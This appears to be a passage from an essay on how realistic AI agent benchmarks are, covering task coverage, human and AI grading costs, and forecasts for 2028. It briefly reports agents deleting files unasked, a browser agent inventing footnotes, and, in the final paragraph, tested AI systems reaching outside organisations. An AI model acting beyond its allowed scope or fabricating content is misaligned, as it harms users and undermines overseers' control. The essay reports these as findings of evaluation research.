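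The researchers examined 522 prominent benchmarks, drawn from two public indices, award-winning or specially featured conference papers, and AI companies' reports. A language model read the paper or web page describing each benchmark and labelled the benchmark for each condition. A benchmark "mentions" a condition if the paper discusses it anywhere, even as a limitation. It "claims" the condition only if the paper states that it is part of the benchmark's tasks, surroundings or grading. It "measures" the condition if the paper reports a separate result for it, such as how much scores fall when the condition is present. The language model had to support each label with an exact quotation, and the researchers discarded any label whose quotation they couldn't find in the text.

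By this rule, 60% of the benchmarks mention at least one of the six conditions, 23% claim one and 16% measure one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index claim none. A large set of documents doesn't count as dispersed information if the system can open them all without anyone's help, so the cluttered folders in APEX-Agents would not qualify by themselves.

The study labeled papers rather than tasks, so it will have missed conditions that designers included but did not write about. Two of its four authors, Barres and Barton, work for Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents and may gain from demand for more elaborate tests. The finding is still plausible, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both state that they left out work with other people.

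Organisational conditions are becoming more common. Only one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 claims any, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Part of this rise reflects which benchmarks have recently been added to the indices. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference benchmarks selected for involving organisations or games, and 77% claimed at least one condition. Researchers can evidently build such tests, but others seldom adopt them as standard measures.

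The weakness of AI systems doesn't seem to be the reason. In τ²-bench, an earlier customer service test by Barres and others, a system has to guide a customer through some of the steps instead of doing everything itself. Compared with working alone, success fell by 18% for one OpenAI model and 25% for another. These are substantial losses, but scores stayed well above the floor. Even tests set in organisations tend to use simpler forms of that setting. Of the 272 organisational and game benchmarks with dispersed or contradictory information, only 19 mainly place the missing knowledge with colleagues or other members of an organisation.

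### Which jobs the tests cover

Even if each test represents its task well, a collection of tests can leave out most jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the occupations and activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. In a check of 90 of the sampled tasks, the model's matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

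The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks mostly tested getting information and working with computers, and rarely tested dealing with other people.

These percentages depend on which 43 benchmarks the researchers chose and how many tasks they sampled from each, so they are only a rough guide to the field's focus. GDPval is a partial exception, since no other benchmark in the collection covered more kinds of work. Wang and colleagues blame the imbalance on "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results.

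### Anson Ho's trial

Anson Ho of Epoch AI used a simpler check on what the benchmarks miss. He gave AI agents three tasks from his own job and described the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). By then GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, but none of the agents he tried completed any of his tasks to his satisfaction.

Ho first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty settings. Claude Code quickly produced a working page, but many of the economic model's predictions were badly wrong and some features were missing. He then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a forecasting survey and asked for an article like one he had already published. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small faults that he would rather have started again.

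The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious clicking. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, transferred the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes and formatted them incorrectly. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

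One judge and three tasks are too few to establish a success rate. Ho deliberately chose tasks he expected to be difficult for AI, spent no more than an hour on each attempt, and knew that a machine had done the work. Newer agents may well do better, but the trial shows where systems fail. The copying task needs no professional expertise and takes a person less than a third as long as the average GDPval task. It is difficult because it involves working across two websites with their own buttons and quirks, and GDPval leaves out such surroundings.

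### Why the remaining gaps persist

Money and training both give AI companies reasons to concentrate on programming. Ho points out that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. By these figures, software engineers earn about nine times as much in total as writers. He adds that companies find it hard to improve a model at writing because the results are hard to score. For training, Vidgen and colleagues recommend scoring an answer by the share of required facts it contains, since this rewards partial progress.

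Pay can't fully explain which jobs get tested, because management is also highly paid and mostly digital, yet few tests cover it. A program can check code, while a manager's decision may take months to prove right or wrong, which suggests that the difficulty of grading also matters. Grading strongly shaped even the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges. It excluded work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, including the hidden parts of websites, and work whose results take time to appear. This left out some programming and favoured design, video and music.

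GDPval was also expensive. Ho estimates that paying experts to do all 1,320 tasks once would cost about $700,000, and that the whole project probably cost millions. He argues that benchmark tasks are tidy because tests need to run automatically, quickly and often. That doesn't fully explain GDPval, whose tasks are tidy even though OpenAI paid people to grade the results. Letting a system question its client adds a separate expense, because somebody has to play the client in every run and treat every system alike. A language model can play the client cheaply, but Barres and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether simulated people are good substitutes for real ones.

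The weakness of AI systems explains less of what these tests leave out than it would have ten years earlier. Mazeika and colleagues published a test on which the best system failed 97.5% of the time, so the prospect of very low scores did not deter them. GDPval describes its lack of interaction as a limit of the first version and says that work on it is under way. It does not suggest that systems would be unable to cope with interactive tasks.

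Unreliable systems can still indirectly keep a test artificial, because they make realistic surroundings dangerous. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files without being asked in 36 of 30,720 runs, or about one in 850. Those files were copies, but the same error rate in a working law firm could destroy a client's documents. A designer therefore has good reason to build an imitation office even when a real one is available.

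## Forecasting how realistic future benchmarks will be

By 2026 developers could build tests from paid professional work, but the tests still left out colleagues, clients and much of the disorder of an office. Whether benchmarks in 2028 will include more of these depends on why developers have left them out. The capability, priorities and cost explanations lead to different forecasts, which anyone can check later if they are about things people can count.

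### What to count in 2028

A forecaster first has to decide which benchmarks to count, since there will always be a few examples to support either side. Forecasters could reuse the rule that Barres and colleagues used to choose their 522 prominent benchmarks, and that study's results give starting points for several measures. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* provides another starting point, reporting that benchmarks for AI agents together covered 56.5% of work activities. GDPval, the broadest, covered 47.8%.

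| Measure | Rule for counting | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from real work | Most tasks began as work that somebody needed done | No comparable count |
| Changing surroundings | Relevant conditions change while the system works | 45 of 522 prominent benchmarks (9%) |
| Human grading | People decide at least half of the score | No comparable count |
| Organisational conditions | The paper claims at least one of the six conditions | 118 of 522 (23%) |
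| Knowledge held by colleagues | The system has to get information from people it works with | 4 of 522 (under 1%) |
| Range of work | Agent benchmarks together cover the activity | 56.5% of work activities |

Small changes in these shares could be due to chance. Among prominent benchmarks published in 2026, 33% claim an organisational condition. If a similar number are published in 2028, the standard error of the difference between the two years' shares will be about 6 percentage points, so only a 2028 share below about 21% or above about 44% would be clear evidence of a change.

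When Barres and colleagues repeated their automatic labelling on 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the labels for claimed conditions, so the method is fairly consistent. But the count could still rise if designers described the same tasks in more fashionable terms. Counting benchmarks in which simulated colleagues hold the missing knowledge is a stricter check, because designers have to build those colleagues.

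### What each explanation forecasts

If weak AI systems were the main obstacle to realistic benchmarks, benchmarks should become more realistic as systems improve, even if the funders and grading costs stay the same. This forecast would be wrong if systems improved greatly by 2028 and the share of realistic benchmarks did not change. That could easily happen, because designers can make a test harder without making it realistic. For example, staff at Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step in the manual first used each part. The best systems scored about 40%. Epoch AI also proposed changes to older reasoning tests, but only one of them, accepting answers that are hard to grade, would clearly make the tests more like ordinary professional work.

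According to the priorities explanation, the forecast depends on who pays for tests and what they want to know. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a legal test made with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. The test has 1,749 tasks from 24 areas of law and scores finished work such as memos. The best model listed scores 27.4%. A company like Harvey has reason to prefer memos to exam questions, so legal tests should become more realistic if such companies pay for more of the prominent ones. If they do and the tests still consist mainly of exam questions, the priorities explanation will look weak.

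Other sponsors want to know things that artificial tests can answer better. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) asks whether AI can get better at a task through repeated attempts. Epoch AI studies this by having systems play a long board game many times. To find out whether models can reason about unfamiliar material, it uses puzzles from a game it does not name, which companies are unlikely to have trained their models on. Ordinary office work would be less suitable, since companies want their models to be good at it and probably train them on it.

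If cost kept early benchmarks unrealistic, benchmarks should become more realistic as tasks and grading get cheaper, especially in fields where they are now expensive. Cheaper grading should make more difference in law than in programming, which already has free test suites. The cost explanation would look weak if grading legal work became cheap and reliable but designers kept writing multiple-choice questions about law.

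| If only this changes by 2028 | Capability forecast | Priorities forecast | Cost forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems become much more capable | Realism rises | Little change | Little change |
| Companies with customers choose more of the tests, on the same budgets | Little change | Realism rises in their fields | Little change |
| Reliable grading becomes much cheaper | Little change | Little change | Realism rises, most where grading is now expensive |

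All three will probably change together, as they did in the early 2020s, and new sponsors usually bring money as well as different questions. Comparing fields is therefore more useful than following the overall trend. For example, suppose systems become good at both bookkeeping and managing staff, and employers offer to pay for tests of both, but realistic tests appear only for bookkeeping. The difficulty of grading a manager's decisions could explain the difference, but capability and the sponsors' priorities could not easily do so.

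### OSWorld 2.0 and ARC-AGI-3

The designers of two 2026 benchmarks responded to improving systems in very different ways. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced a test of computer use on which Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. A typical task in the original took a person about two minutes, while the 108 tasks in the new version take a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the system has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds the receipts in an email account, checks them against bank records and looks up an employee number in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the system should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the system should ask the user before submitting anything.

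Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result on OSWorld 2.0 at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks and averaging 54.8% with partial credit. The benchmark fits the capability explanation fairly well, because its designers moved to longer and more realistic work after systems had mastered short tasks, and the best system started well above zero.

Yuan and colleagues found that people rarely share complete professional workflows, which often involve sensitive data or private software. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but were expensive to repeat on a large scale. A small team of trained annotators therefore created about 90% of the test's tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. A forecaster who applies the rule strictly might not count such tasks as coming from real work. Only 10 of the 108 tasks have surroundings that change while the system works, and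 only six test whether it asks the user for information when it should.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out three months earlier, tests systems on small puzzle games rather than office work. A system plays on a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without being told either. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable objects such as keys, and avoid conventions such as green for "go". The designers wanted to test reasoning without help from acquired knowledge.

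People can solve all the games, but the best AI system at launch scored 0.50%. The scoring rule makes low scores likely, because a system that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level gets only 1% for that level. But in September 2026 the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software.

The Foundation's stated aim, in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), was a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI". Weak systems and a lack of money don't explain why ARC-AGI-3 is so abstract. Systems could already do a good deal of professional work, and the test was expensive. The Foundation set up its own game studio, had ten members of the public try each game, and estimated that a full evaluation of a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Abstract tests can also attract plenty of attention. The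 Foundation's 2025 contest, which used an earlier version, drew 1,455 teams.

Rising scores gave the designers of both benchmarks a reason to make a harder test. One team chose expense claims and the other chose coloured grids, which suggests that better systems create demand for new tests, but whether those tests are realistic depends on their designers' priorities. Two examples cannot show how often designers will choose realistic tasks, but they make it unlikely that artificial tests will disappear just because systems can do realistic work.

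### The price of human grading

Suppose a test has 240 tasks, three people grade each result, and each grading takes half an hour at $50 an hour. The 720 gradings would take 360 hours and cost $18,000 for each system tested. Testing ten systems four times a year would cost $720,000. The cost could be much lower for work that people can judge at a glance, or much higher for work that only senior lawyers can judge.

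How much that $18,000 matters depends on what the systems cost to run. In the main OSWorld 2.0 results, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best setting, and MiniMax M3, the cheapest model, cost about $2.40. At those prices, 240 tasks would cost about $17,400 for Claude and $580 for MiniMax. Human grading would roughly double the cost of testing Claude and make testing MiniMax about 32 times as expensive.

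Human grading may therefore spread first in tests of a few leading systems. In Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham points out that it is now easy to run a benchmark on an interesting new model from a little-known company, but would be harder with human judges. He is willing to accept slower and more expensive scores to learn about work that people care about.

Another way to reduce the cost is to use existing judges. Burnham suggests entering AI stories in short-story competitions. His colleague Tom Adamczewski suggests that academic reviewers might spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on papers by AI, perhaps with AI companies paying them well. Some academic fields already have too few reviewers, so this would work only if the money attracted more of them. If realistic tests became more common wherever such arrangements existed, that would be evidence for the cost explanation.

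### AI graders

An AI model could do the same 720 gradings far more cheaply. At an invented price of 25 cents each, they would cost $180. If the model graded as well as humans, designers could afford to test memos, designs and business plans as often as they now test short answers. If the cost explanation is right, benchmarks would then become much more realistic.

AI graders seem most reliable when they check something narrow. OSWorld 2.0 used a program for grading wherever possible and left only 11.53% of the total score to an AI grader. The AI grader answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited picture met a particular requirement, and was first tested on examples of correct and incorrect work. These questions resemble the fact-checking in APEX-Agents, where an AI grader almost always agreed with experts.

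Overall quality is harder to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader for GDPval, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the grader looks almost as good as a person.

A simple calculation shows why this comparison can mislead. Suppose graders choose between two options, only one of which is right, and make mistakes independently. Two equally accurate people who agree 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time. An AI grader that agreed with them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. If three such people voted, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. Asking the same AI model three times would help much less if it tended to repeat its mistakes. Real grading is messier, since experts may reasonably prefer different pieces of work.

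Letting a model grade its own work is also risky. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a set of runs on OSWorld 2.0 in which the same Qwen model did the tasks, acted as the AI grader and played the user who answered its questions. A model that overlooks a requirement while working might overlook it again while grading. This probably had a limited effect on the scores because programs did most of the grading, but it could do serious harm in a test that relied on AI judgement alone.

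The two Epoch AI researchers differ on how promising AI graders are. Adamczewski wants people to work out how to use them well. Burnham accepts detailed checklists like the ones in APEX-Agents, but he is unsure how much to trust AI judgements of quality and finds automatic checks and human judges more promising. Their disagreement matters for forecasts because few people will trust a realistic benchmark if they don't trust its grader, even if the grading is cheap.

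### Whether real work fits into a benchmark

Adamczewski also doubts that better design can close the gap between benchmarks and work. He suspects that something about long, complicated tasks makes them inherently difficult to fit into a test. He points out that OpenAI presented GDPval as a possible early sign of automation, but its rising scores don't seem to match productivity statistics. If he is right, benchmarks could become more realistic by every measure in the first table and still provide little evidence of whether AI can do a job.

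Burnham thinks people expected too much of GDPval, partly because of its name. He cites his colleague Florian Brand, who compared GDPval's tasks to fixing software bugs. AI systems that could fix bugs changed how programmers spend their time without replacing them, and high scores on GDPval might mean something similar for other professions. In their joint report, Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful in practice as it improved on such tests, but they did not think high scores would mean AI could do whole jobs.

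One way to test these views is to compare benchmark scores with repeated trials at a workplace. Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed such trials when he tried to automate his own job, and Epoch AI has since run a larger one. According to its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had tested six models on tasks from its own work. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Adamczewski's view would gain support if scores on realistic benchmarks kept rising while results in trials like this hardly changed.

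Some evaluations already do without a fixed set of tasks. In Andon Café, an AI agent owns and runs a real café. Epoch AI expects more experiments of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. The research group CRUX is organising evaluations in real settings where nobody can define success precisely or grade it automatically. These case studies are very realistic, but most would not count as benchmarks under the definition used here. The share of realistic benchmarks could therefore stay flat until 2028 even if researchers put much more effort into testing AI in real work.

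### Secrecy, training data and safety

Many of the most realistic tests may never be published. Burnham assumes that AI companies have large private collections of tests and are seeking cases from other businesses. He gives the example of an insurance company where a senior claims adjuster approves reports by junior staff. An AI company could have the adjuster judge a model's report in the same way. It would have good reasons to keep the results private, since the cases might contain customers' information and reveal what the AI company was working on. If private tests become more common, published benchmarks will understate how much realism companies are willing to pay for.

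Private tests also help keep test material out of training data. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the number-to-colour mapping from earlier ARC puzzles, although its instructions didn't mention the puzzles or the colours. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of similar material. For ARC-AGI-3, it kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones.

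Designers of realistic tests have less freedom to do this. They cannot invent an unfamiliar kind of invoice without making the task less like accounting, and a company that wants its model to be good at accounting will train it on invoices. The resulting score may still be useful to a customer with ordinary invoices, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know how a model copes with unfamiliar work. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from direct copying but makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions like those OpenAI's auditors found in public programming tests.

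Safety can also limit realism. In 2026, AI systems under test reached outside organisations, and Anthropic then temporarily suspended external cyber evaluations, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). More capable systems could therefore make some tests less realistic, contrary to the forecast based on the capability explanation.
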